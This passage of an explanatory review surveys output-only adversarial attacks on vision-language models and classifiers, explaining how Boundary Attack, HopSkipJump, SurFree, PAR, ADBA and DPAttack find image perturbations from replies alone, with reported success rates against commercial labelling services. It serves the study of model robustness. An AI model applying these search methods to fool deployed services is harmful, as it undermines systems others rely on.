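# Output-only black-box attacks on vision-language models

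## What counts as an output-only attack on a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, usually a question about the image, and generates text in reply. Examples include LLaVA, whose weights anyone can download, and the models behind commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In an output-only attack, someone tries to make such a model answer wrongly by sending it inputs and reading its replies, without access to its weights, its design or the probabilities it computes.

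Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Vision-language models have the same weakness. Most methods for exploiting it require access to the internals of the model or of a similar one. Output-only attacks do not, so in principle any customer of a commercial service could mount one. Attacks that aim to bypass a model's safety training use some of the same search methods, but they are a separate subject.

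### From image to answer

*B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) lists the components of fourteen open models (models with downloadable weights), all of which have an image encoder, a connecting module and a language model. In LLaVA-1.5, a simple case, the encoder divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the square shows given the rest of the picture. The connecting module, here a small neural network, converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the question as a single sequence. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete.

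The language model receives the image encoder's vectors, not the pixels. If a change to a photograph of a dog moves those vectors towards those of a fish, the text will usually describe a fish. Many models also share an encoder. Nine of the fourteen models in *B-AVIBench* took theirs from CLIP, and twelve kept the encoder frozen, exactly as its makers had released it.

CLIP is an image-text matching model. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and it outputs only a score for how well a caption fits an image. Some attack papers study only matching models. For example, *Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that retrieve captions for images and images for captions. These results do not carry over directly to models that generate free text.

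A chat window user sees only the words the model picked, not their probabilities. The model can also pick words partly at random, so the same image and question may produce different replies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) mentions this randomness as a technicality, but it is a source of noise for an attacker who has only the replies.

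### Adversarial examples

A model correctly answers yes when asked whether a photograph contains a dog. An attacker then adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, to the photograph. A person still sees a dog, but the model now answers no. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 57 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They chose photographs that every model under test recognised correctly before the attack.

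This attack is untargeted because any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack seeks a specific answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Zhang, Ding and colleagues test for this by asking whether the image contains, for example, a fish and no dog, and they count a yes as a success. Zhao and colleagues give an example with open-ended text, in which a model called BLIP-2 captioned a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car after a targeted perturbation. The target was a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911, so the caption matched the target's meaning but not its wording.

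Papers define a successful attack differently. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a targeted success as a reply that exactly matches the chosen text, and an untargeted success as any reply that differs from the original. Taken literally, the untargeted definition would count a harmless paraphrase of the right answer as a success. The paper's experiments instead use text similarity, measured between the vectors that a text encoder assigns to the two texts. A targeted attack must raise the reply's similarity to the chosen text above 0.8, and an untargeted attack must lower its similarity to the original reply below 0.6. *B-AVIBench* scores each reply against the correct answer by the rules of the task and counts a success when the score falls to zero. An attack success rate means little unless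 the reader knows which of these rules was used.

### How large a change?

Without some restriction an attacker could simply replace the dog with a picture of a fish. The usual restriction is a perturbation limit, written ε. Each pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, and each value runs from 0 to 255. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attack must satisfy

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

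over all values i. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets every value move up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255. The other common measure is the L2 distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², which grows with the number of values that change as well as with the size of each change.

| ε | Share of the full range | Where a mid-grey value of 128 may end up | Largest possible L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 120 to 136 | 12.2 |
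| 16/255 | 6.3% | 112 to 144 | 24.3 |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 96 to 160 | 48.7 |

The last column is for a 224 × 224-pixel image, with values rescaled to between 0 and 1, in which all 150,528 values change by the full ε.

At 8/255, most people would notice nothing in a busy photograph. At 16/255, a fine grain may show in smooth areas such as sky or a plain wall. At 32/255, anyone who looks can usually see the pattern, especially if the attack alters the image in square blocks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues use square blocks at 32/255 and call the perturbations imperceptible, which is an overstatement. Ai and colleagues mostly use 16/255 and describe noise at 64/255 as noticeable.

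The limit does not restrict how much of the picture changes. Ai and colleagues divide each image into 49 tiles and alter at most four of them. At the same ε, a perturbation confined to four tiles can reach only two sevenths of the L2 distance in the table. *B-AVIBench* sets no ε for its search attacks, which first find any image that makes the model fail and then try to reduce its L2 distance from the original. Because this distance depends on resolution, the benchmark always measures it at 224 × 224 pixels.

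### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction the probability of a chosen answer responds to a small change in each value of the image. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the gradient for all 150,528 values at once, and repeated small steps along it soon lead to an adversarial example. Papers call this white-box access, but they label partial access inconsistently. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the image encoder alone and calls the setting white-box, while *InstructTA* (2023) assumes that the attacker knows only the encoder and calls it grey-box.

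A score-based attack uses the model's output probabilities but not its weights. The attacker has to try changes one after another, and can learn from each. If the probability of "yes" to the dog question drops from 0.98 to 0.95, the reply is still yes, but the attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it.

In a transfer attack, as *AnyAttack* (2024) describes it, the attacker computes the adversarial image on a fully accessible surrogate model and then gives the finished image to the victim model. Zhao and colleagues caution that success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Shared encoders make success more likely.

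In the remaining case, the attacker sees only the final text. Most trial changes leave the answer to the dog question at yes, though with luck one eventually changes it to no. The attacker cannot tell a change that nearly worked from one that did nothing. Attacks under this restriction are called decision-based, or hard-label, attacks.

The surrogate does not fit neatly into this order, because it belongs to the attacker and does not affect what the attacker can see of the victim. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes a strict setting in which the attacker cannot see even the victim's outputs. This attacker learns less from the victim than an output-only attacker does, but can use the surrogate's gradients. One variant of the attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) combines queries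 with surrogates. The attacker queries the victim to find out which meanings it is most easily steered towards, then computes the perturbation entirely on surrogates. The attacker sees only text from the victim, but the replies do not directly shape the pixels, so the paper's term "query-assisted transfer" fits better than "output-only".

Commercial services often expose only text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues say this is because consumer products tend to embed the model in a larger application, and because some providers, such as Anthropic, deliberately expose as little information as possible. However, a closed model (one that customers reach only through its provider's service) may expose more than text. In the group's 2025 experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned token probabilities, but the Claude models did not.

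To learn from replies, an attack must send queries, each of which is one input to the victim. The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may send. *B-AVIBench* allows 1,500 per attack. Zhang, Ding and colleagues allow 1,000, but many of their queries contain two images for the model to compare. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* does not count the final test of the finished image, so under its convention a pure transfer attack uses no queries.

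### Three kinds of output-only attack

The most demanding kind is adaptive search, in which the attacker changes the image, reads the reply, and uses it to choose what to try next. Zhang, Ding and colleagues use this method, as do Ai and colleagues.

Fixed corruptions need no search. The attacker blurs the image, adds noise or simulates fog, and submits the result without using earlier replies. *B-AVIBench* applies 19 such distortions at three strengths to each of its 2,550 test items, producing 145,350 altered inputs that can all be computed before querying the model. These corruptions count as output-only attacks because they need nothing from inside the model, even though bad weather and poor cameras can produce the same effects without an attacker. They also give a baseline for search-based attacks, which must do more damage than ordinary blur to justify their queries. An attacker who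 tried all 57 versions of an image and kept the most damaging one would already be doing a crude search.

The remaining kind of attack changes the wording and leaves the picture as it is. The ten text methods in *B-AVIBench* include misspelling words, swapping in synonyms, deleting words and rephrasing the instruction. Most of these methods search over words instead of pixels, guided by the model's score on a whole set of questions that share an instruction. The benchmark also contains 55,000 questions that test for social bias and for recognition of unsafe content. These fall outside the definition because they are new images and questions, with no original input to perturb.

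### "Black-box" attacks and the claims to be first

The term "black-box" rules out access to the victim's weights but very little else, and few papers that advertise a black-box attack use the term to mean an output-only one. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) has both "transferable" and "black-box" in its subtitle, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) also concerns transfer. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) uses the term for both query and transfer attacks. In SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, black-box attackers have the same access as any member of the public, which can include confidence scores.

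Three papers each claim to be first. *B-AVIBench* (2024) claims to be the first to adapt decision-based image attacks, which need no output probabilities, to vision-language models. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim the first method that optimises adversarial examples on black-box vision-language models "without relying on transferability". Ai and colleagues (2026) claim the first hard-label attack.

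Read literally, the two later claims are false. The search attacks in *B-AVIBench* fit both descriptions because they start from random noise, use no surrogate and improve the image using the victim's replies. Zhang, Ding and colleagues do not cite the benchmark. Ai and colleagues cite it but group it with attacks that follow gradients from the victim or a surrogate, which is wrong for its decision-based part.

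Work by Zhao and colleagues in 2023 poses a separate problem for the 2024 claim. Their attack starts from an image computed on a surrogate model and refines it by querying the victim. *B-AVIBench* sets this work aside on the ground that such query attacks require output probabilities. But the equations in the 2023 paper use only the victim's reply, which a separate text encoder compares with the target text. Only the starting image keeps the attack from being output-only, and it is easy to remove. Ai and colleagues re-ran the method without the surrogate as a hard-label baseline for their own attack.

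Narrower versions of the claims are easier to defend. *B-AVIBench* applied existing decision-based searches from image classifiers to vision-language models, but tested them only on open models. Zhang, Ding and colleagues have the victim model judge which of two images is closer to the goal, and they also tested closed models. Their threat model is the strictest of the three because it forbids all auxiliary models. It would exclude the attack of Ai and colleagues, which uses a text encoder to compare replies. The novelty of that attack is that it confines the perturbation to a few sensitive tiles. If an output-only attack only has to rely on the victim's final replies and avoid using a surrogate for the victim, then a text encoder on the attacker's own machine is allowed, and *B-AVIBench*, from 2024, has the earliest claim of the three.

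## How can an attack search when it learns only whether the answer changed?

Researchers first built decision-based attacks for image classifiers. A classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, and the same image gets the same label every time, so the attacker always knows whether an attempt worked. *B-AVIBench* later adapted three of these methods (the Boundary Attack, SurFree and PAR) to generated text. The search is easiest to follow on a classifier, though.

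### The decision boundary

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where one region meets another. In an untargeted attack, the only boundary that matters is between images that get the right label and images that get any other. The attacker wants a point just across it, as close to the original image as possible.

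Suppose an attacker changes two pixels by amounts a and b, so the original image is at (0,0). If the label flips wherever a + b is at least 6, the boundary is the straight line through (6,0) and (0,6). The point on it nearest the original is (3,3), at an L2 distance of √18, or about 4.24.

The attacker sees no probabilities, only the same reply at (0,0), (1,0) and (2,3). Let the function φ equal −1 for a right answer and +1 for a wrong one. It is flat on both sides of the boundary between right and wrong answers and jumps at the boundary, so the attacker has no slope to follow. A small change to the input can alter the reply only next to the boundary.

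Decision-based attacks therefore work in the opposite direction from most others. They start with an image that the model already gets wrong, however damaged it looks, and reduce the damage while keeping the answer wrong. The starting image is usually random noise. For a targeted attack, it can be any photograph with the chosen label.

### Finding the boundary by halving

Suppose the attacker starts at (10,0), where the label is wrong. The midpoint between this image and the original is (5,0), where the label is right, so the boundary lies between 5 and 10. The next midpoint, (7.5,0), gives a wrong label, and so does (6.25,0), while (5.625,0) gives the right one. After seven queries, the attacker knows the boundary lies between 5.94 and 6.02. This method, called binary search or bisection, takes few queries because each one halves the remaining gap.

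Bisection approaches (6,0) but can't improve on it, because it searches only the straight line between the starting image and the original. The distance from the original is now 6, but 4.24 is possible. To get closer, the attack has to change direction.

The choice of direction matters more when an image has more pixels. If the boundary is flat and m is the shortest distance to it, the distance along a line at an angle ψ to the shortest route is m / cos ψ. In the example ψ is 45°, so the distance is 1.41 times m. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and with that many, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The typical cosine is about 1/√150,528, or 1/388, so bisection from random noise would stop at a distance several hundred times m. Real boundaries are not exactly flat, but *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) cites experiments in which the boundaries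 of deep networks were smooth and only slightly curved.

### The Boundary Attack: a random walk

The first method to work on full-size photographs was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Each round has two moves:

1. The attacker takes a small random step sideways, adjusted so that the distance from the original stays the same, and queries the model.
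2. If the answer is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and queries again. If that answer is wrong too, the new image replaces the old one.

After a failure at either move, the attacker discards the step and draws another.

Suppose the walk has reached (6,0) and the sideways step is a tenth of its distance from the original. A step upwards leads to about (5.97, 0.60). The coordinates sum to 6.57, so the label is still wrong. Moving 5% closer to the original gives (5.67, 0.57), where the sum is 6.24 and the distance has fallen to 5.70. A step downwards would have led to (5.97, −0.60), where the sum is 5.37 and the label is right, so the attacker would have rejected it.

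Half the sideways steps succeed here, and Brendel and colleagues use this success rate to set the step size. Next to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the side of the wrong answer. If far fewer do, the step is too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attacker shortens it. The attacker adjusts the length of the inward step in the same way, using that step's own success rate. At (3,3), every sideways step lands on the side of the right answer, so the steps shrink towards zero and the search ends.

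The Boundary Attack uses all its queries on trial steps, and on a real image nearly all of those steps bring almost no gain. Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million queries per image before the attack converged when run against ResNet-50, a standard classifier. DeepFool, a gradient-based method, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were nearly as small as DeepFool's, however, with a median squared change per pixel value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a stronger gradient method in most comparisons, had a median of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Over the image's 150,528 values, the Boundary Attack's median is equivalent to an L2 distance of about 0.12, far below anything a person could see. An attacker who only wants a change too faint to notice can stop much earlier.

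Attacks that read only labels can also get past defences that block gradient-based attacks by making a network's gradients vanish. Brendel and colleagues tested one such defence, defensive distillation, on two small classifiers. A simple gradient attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its median squared change was 17% larger than without the defence on handwritten digits, and a little over twice as large on small colour photographs.

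They also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name each model returned. These models were harder to attack than the research classifiers, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise. The paper shows five successes for each model but gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible without measuring how often it works.

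The Boundary Attack can use any test of success that the attacker can compute from the output, provided that some starting image passes it. Brendel and colleagues mention errors in transcribed speech as an example. This flexibility makes the method usable on a model that replies in sentences.

### HopSkipJump: estimating a slope from signs

A rejected step in the Boundary Attack goes to waste, although it contains information. If a small step from the boundary restores the right answer, the opposite step probably leads further into wrong answers. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of reply to estimate the direction at right angles to the boundary:

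g ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b, summed over b = 1, …, B

Here x is a point on the boundary, each u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance and B is the number of trial steps, or probes. The formula averages the directions after reversing those that restore the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove that, at the boundary, the direction of the expected average approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks towards zero.

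From (6,0), the attack tries one step in each of four directions. The steps right and up keep the label wrong, so they contribute (1,0) and (0,1). The steps left and down restore the correct label, so the formula reverses them, and they also contribute (1,0) and (0,1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which points along the diagonal, exactly the correct direction. Random directions would give a rougher estimate.

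The attacker then jumps in this direction. In the first round the jump has length 6, the current distance from the original, and leads to (10.24, 4.24). Bisecting back towards the original then brings the attacker to (4.24, 1.76), which is 4.59 from the original. A second round, with another estimate and a shorter jump, reduces the distance to 4.36. If a jump lands on an image with the right label, the attacker halves the jump until the label is wrong.

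Bisection ends slightly on the wrong-answer side of the boundary, where more than half of the probes may return +1. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average of φ from each reply before weighting the directions, which makes the estimate less noisy.

Most of the queries are probes. The first round uses 100 and round t uses 100√t. Bisection adds 26 queries per round for a 224 × 224 image at the paper's stopping rule for L2 distance. On a flat boundary, 100 random probes would raise the typical cosine with the true direction from 1/388 to about 1/49. The estimate would still be 89° off, but it can shorten the distance to the boundary several-fold, because the distance along the estimated direction is inversely proportional to that cosine. The cosine grows with the square root of the number of probes, so doubling it takes four times as many.

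Chen and colleagues measured the median L2 distance for 100 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

For comparison, changing every value by 8/255 produces a distance of 12.2. HopSkipJump got below that within 1,000 queries when any wrong label would do, but needed between 5,000 and 20,000 queries to produce a chosen label. The targeted search starts from a photograph of something else, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it sometimes gets stuck because of a bad starting photograph.

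The published settings also require the attacker to send very precise numbers. The paper sets δ to the current distance divided by the number of values in the image. At a distance of 40, δ is 0.00027 for the whole image, or less than a millionth for a typical value. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so saving a probe as a file would round nearly all of it away. A model running on the researcher's own computer accepts the unrounded numbers, but an attacker using a service that takes only image files would need much larger probes, which would make the estimate less reliable.

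### SurFree: a search over angles

The adversarial image does not improve while a HopSkipJump attacker is collecting probes. Maho and colleagues plotted distance against the number of queries and found long plateaus for HopSkipJump and two related attacks. Their method, SurFree, uses no queries to estimate a gradient and tries more directions instead.

Let x₀ be the original, d the distance to the current boundary point, and u the direction towards that point. The attacker draws a random direction v at right angles to u and considers only images of the form

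z(θ) = x₀ + d cos θ (u cos θ + v sin θ)

These images lie on a circle that passes through the original and the current boundary point. At θ = 0° the formula gives the current point, and at 90° it gives the original. The distance from the original is d cos θ, so a larger angle means a smaller perturbation. If the boundary is flat and some angle gives a wrong answer, every smaller angle on the same side does too, so the attacker can bisect over the angle.

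In the two-pixel example, d is 6, u points right and v points up, so z(θ) = (6 cos² θ, 6 cos θ sin θ). At 30° the image is (4.5, 2.6) and the label is wrong. At 60° it is (1.5, 2.6) and the label is right. The label changes at 45°, at (3, 3), where the distance has fallen from 6 to 4.24, the smallest possible. With the paper's default settings, the search tests 30° first and refines only as far as 40° in one pass, which leaves a distance of about 4.60 for later passes to reduce.

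With those settings, testing a new direction takes at most six queries, at 30°, 20° and 10° on either side. If one of these angles works, bisection takes up to ten more queries. If none works, the attacker draws another direction.

A two-pixel image has only one line at right angles to u, which happens to be useful, but an image with 150,528 values has 150,527 independent ones, and most of them barely help. Maho and colleagues therefore build v from smooth patterns in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as in JPEG compression, rather than drawing it from all possible directions. They also make v stronger where the photograph has more detail. On ImageNet, this lowered the mean distance after 1,000 queries from 17.2 to 10.2.

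In a comparison on 350 photographs with the classifier ResNet-18, every attack began from the same starting images. Within 500 queries, SurFree found an adversarial image within an L2 distance of 10 from the original for 44% of the photographs, against 13% for HopSkipJump. At 2,000 queries the figures were 73% and 40%. But QEBA, which estimates gradients from smooth patterns, overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries, and at 10,000 its mean distance was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree.

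Maho and colleagues found that HopSkipJump got only 23% of images within a distance of 10 after 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues reported a median distance of 9.8, which implies that more than half of their images were within 10. The two groups used different networks and photographs, and the attack's settings also matter, so comparing results within one experiment is much safer than comparing them across papers.

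### PAR: removing noise one patch at a time

The Boundary Attack shrinks the whole perturbation together. If one part of the image needs its noise to keep the answer wrong, that part holds up the rest. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, found that this is a particular problem with vision transformers, classifiers that cut an image into squares much as LLaVA's encoder does. When they measured the effect of noise square by square, many squares turned out not to need any. Their method, PAR, finds and cleans those areas:

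1. The attacker divides the noisy image into large patches and records how much noise each contains.
2. The attacker restores the original pixels in the noisiest patch and queries the model.
3. If the answer is still wrong, the patch stays clean. If the answer becomes right, the noise goes back and the attacker leaves that patch alone for the rest of the round.
4. Once every noisy patch has had its turn, the attacker halves the patch size and begins again, until the patches are too small to be worth a query each.

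Each query therefore tests one patch. PAR never reduces the noise in a patch partway or moves noise from one pixel to another, so it makes no progress from (10,0) in the two-pixel example. All the noise there is in the first pixel, and removing it restores the right answer. If we add a third pixel that has no influence on the label and start at (10,0,8), the distance is 12.8. PAR tries the first pixel and fails, then cleans the third pixel with its second query, which reduces the distance to 10. Reducing it further requires another method.

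Shi and colleagues recommend exactly this combination, in which PAR prepares a starting image for another attack within the same total number of queries. Their results for one vision transformer, as median L2 distances, are:

| Attack | Alone | With PAR first |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| Boundary Attack | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| SurFree | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The starting noise had a median distance of 40.5, and PAR alone reduced it to 4.3. The attacks that did worst alone improved the most. SurFree improved less, and on one of the other four models in the same test its median distance worsened slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01. HopSkipJump did worse than the Boundary Attack here, but Chen and colleagues found the reverse, which is another reason to distrust any single ranking.

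### Comparing two directions without locating the boundary

Many attackers care more about keeping the change to each value within a limit ε than about the total size of the perturbation. A common approach is to move every value by the same amount r, some up and some down, and look for the pattern of ups and downs that flips the label at the smallest r. An earlier attack called RayS starts with every value moving up, reverses the sign of one block of values at a time, and keeps a reversal if it lowers the r needed to flip the label. To check this, RayS locates the boundary by bisection, which takes about ten queries.

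Wang, Zuo and colleagues point out in *ADBA* (AAAI 2025) that the attacker only has to know which of two directions is better, not the exact position of either boundary. The attacker can try both directions at the same strength. If only one flips the label, it has the nearer boundary. If both flip the label, the attacker lowers the strength, and if neither does, the attacker raises it.

For two pixels, compare moving only a with moving both pixels up together. At strength 10 the images are (10,0) and (10,10), and both have the wrong label. At strength 5 they are (5,0) and (5,5). Only the second has the wrong label, so moving both pixels is better. The comparison took four queries, and the attacker still does not know that the two boundaries lie at strengths 6 and 3. (ADBA itself moves every value in every trial, but the comparison works in the same way.)

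Four is also the expected number of queries under the paper's assumptions. Let p be the chance that a direction flips the label at the chosen strength. If the two directions are independent, the chance that exactly one of them flips it is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. The best strength to try is therefore the median of the likely boundary distances. Each attempt then distinguishes the two directions half the time, so the attacker needs an average of two attempts, with two queries each. Two directions that differ only in a few blocks are not really independent, but the measured averages for the median version were between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

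Wang and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 photographs each, a limit of ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and a maximum of 10,000 queries. The median version of their method succeeded on 99.5% to 100% of the photographs. RayS succeeded on 98.8% to 100% but needed more queries on every model. On ResNet-50, RayS averaged 1,244 queries and the new method averaged 686. This reduction matters most to an attacker who can make only a small number of queries.

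In the same experiment, HopSkipJump had a success rate of only 12.7% on ResNet-50. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose version for per-value limits had a median change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, well inside the limit of 0.05. Different weights or attack settings may explain the gap. The improvement over RayS is more trustworthy, since RayS performed well in the same test.

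### A low-cost attack on CLIP and image-labelling services

ADBA starts by raising every pixel value, which is a poor first guess. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a pattern computed from the photograph without any queries. Its attack, DPAttack, divides the photograph into small square blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency, from smooth shading to fine texture, varies from block to block. It then generates random noise with the same variation and keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel value. On ResNet-50, this first pattern flipped the label at a median strength of 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's first pattern.

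Liu and colleagues argue that the starting pattern works because models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. Their measurements only partly support this. For image brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 in a vision transformer but only 0.03 in ResNet-50, although the pattern worked well on both. ResNet-50's correlations for the two colour channels were above 0.9.

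DPAttack's search then compares pairs of directions as ADBA does, but it divides the image differently. RayS and ADBA cut the image into equal blocks, which can split a region of the starting pattern whose values all move the same way. DPAttack reverses each such region as a unit, which reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size. In a test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's start and search succeeded on 75.5% of images. Replacing only the start with DPAttack's raised this to 77.0%, and replacing the search as well raised it to 85.5%.

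For the test on CLIP, Liu and colleagues used the matching model as a classifier. CLIP compared each photograph with a list of categories, and the attacker saw only which category scored highest. The photographs came from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions, and the limit was again ε = 0.05. One version of DPAttack chooses a block size for each image, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary models. The other uses a single block size, the one that had the best average success rate. Success rates, in per cent, were:

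| Query limit | ADBA | DPAttack, block size chosen per image | DPAttack, fixed block size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 21.5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 20.5 | 50.0 | 44.5 |
| 1,000 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| 3,000 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 40,000 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 |

The lead is large below 100 queries and nearly gone by 3,000. Each test used 200 images, so the differences of half a percentage point in the bottom row amount to a single image. Many open vision-language models take their image encoder from CLIP, so the result suggests that a few dozen queries can sometimes change such an encoder's output enough to matter. It does not show that a generated answer would change as easily, because a classifier has to pick one category and a slight shift can make it pick a similar one, while a sentence about the same image might stay correct.

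The group also attacked four commercial image-labelling services using ImageNet photographs. At ε = 0.05, the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size succeeded on 100% of images at Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent. ADBA's rates, in the same order, were 83%, 53%, 65% and 33%. DPAttack's successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. At ε = 0.1, where the change is easier to see, its success rates were between 97% and 100%.

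These rates are surprisingly high for so few queries, but the paper's main text does not give the number of images or the query limit behind them. It also does not explain how its general success rule, which counts any label other than the correct one, applies to services that choose from very large vocabularies. A top label that changes from "dog" to "puppy" may still be correct, so if such changes count as successes, the rates overstate the damage. This problem affects the comparison with ADBA less, since both attacks were presumably judged by the same rule. All of these results are also for untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a chosen label is harder and that their starting pattern may not help much with it.

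## How does a free-text answer become a signal for the search?

A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but a generated reply can change and still be correct. Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph of a dog on a rug and the question "What animal is this?" The replies "a dog", "That's a brown Labrador" and "It looks like a puppy on a rug" are all correct. "An animal lying down" is incomplete, and "a dog and a cat" names the right animal but adds a wrong one. An apology for not being able to make out the picture doesn't answer the question, though some attackers would count it as a success.

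An attacker can't treat every new wording as a new label. If the model picks its words partly at random, sending the same unmodified photograph twice may produce two different sentences, which the attacker would wrongly count as a successful attack. The attacker needs a rule that converts any reply into a pass/fail result or a number, and that can handle paraphrases and partial answers. The meaning of the reply may also vary between identical queries, and no such rule can remove that variation.

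### One stray reply in a binary search

In the two-pixel example, the model answers "fish" at (10,0) and "dog" at the original (0,0), and the answer changes at 6. The search first tries (5,0), where the model would normally answer "dog". Suppose it answers "fish" this time. The attacker concludes that the boundary lies between 0 and 5. The next six queries, at 2.5, 3.75, 4.38, 4.69, 4.84 and 4.92, all correctly return "dog", and the search closes in on 5. It ends with (5,0), an image that the model nearly always gets right. The attacker has no warning of this, because a distance of 5 looks better than the true 6.

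The opposite error does less harm. If the model answers "dog" at (7.5,0), where it would normally answer "fish", the search settles near 7.5. The resulting image fools the model but has more noise than necessary.

If each reply has a 5% chance of being wrong, a seven-query search has a 30% chance of at least one error. HopSkipJump uses 26 queries for each bisection of a 224 × 224 image, which raises the chance to 74%. Errors can ruin the result if they come early in the search but barely change it if they come late.

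Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured the damage on a classifier of handwritten digits by changing some of its labels at random. The table gives the median size of the final perturbation, so smaller is better for the attacker:

| Labels changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three replies | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
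| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The middle method sends every query three times and takes the majority answer. At an error rate of 5%, the majority answer is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But the method used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump, and it still lost accuracy at an error rate of 10%.

Voting is wasteful because it repeats every query equally often, although some images need far more repeats than others. When a model draws its answer at random, there is no sharp boundary. The chance of "dog" rises gradually along the line from the damaged image to the original, and around the middle of that rise the two answers are about equally common. Bisection heads straight for this zone, where the replies are least reliable. PopSkipJump, the method of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, assumes that the chance of the original label follows an S-shaped curve:

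p(x) = ν + (1 − 2ν) S(s(x − z))

Here x is the position on the line, S is a function that rises from 0 to 1, z is the centre of the rise, s is its steepness and ν is a background error rate. After each reply, the attacker updates the estimates of z, s and ν, then queries the position that should be most informative.

The attacker can use the same estimates to work out how many random probes the next gradient estimate needs. If replies flip at random with probability ν, that number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ν)². The factor is 1.2 at an error rate of 5%, 1.6 at 10% and 4 at 25%. Averaging over many probes tolerates noise much better than bisection does, because one bad reply in a hundred shifts an average only slightly.

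The researchers set the error rate themselves, so these figures show how fragile a search is at a given rate but not how often a commercial assistant's replies vary. Some services let developers turn off the random choice of words, which removes much of the problem, but a chat window usually has no such setting.

### A task score reduced to pass or fail

*B-AVIBench* counts a task score of zero as a successful attack, so every reply again falls on one side of a boundary or the other. Zhang and colleagues can therefore run the Boundary Attack and its successors almost unchanged.

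How well this handles free text depends on the scoring rule. For extracting information from documents, the rule is the F1 score, which combines the share of the reply's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the reply contains. Suppose the right answer is "12.50 euros" and the attacked model replies "15.20 euros". If the score counts matching words, F1 is 0.5 because one of the two words matches. The attack has then failed even though the amount is wrong, because the test is strict and counts partial answers against the attacker. A reply of "twelve fifty" would be right but score zero, so an unexpected paraphrase can be wrongly counted as a successful attack.

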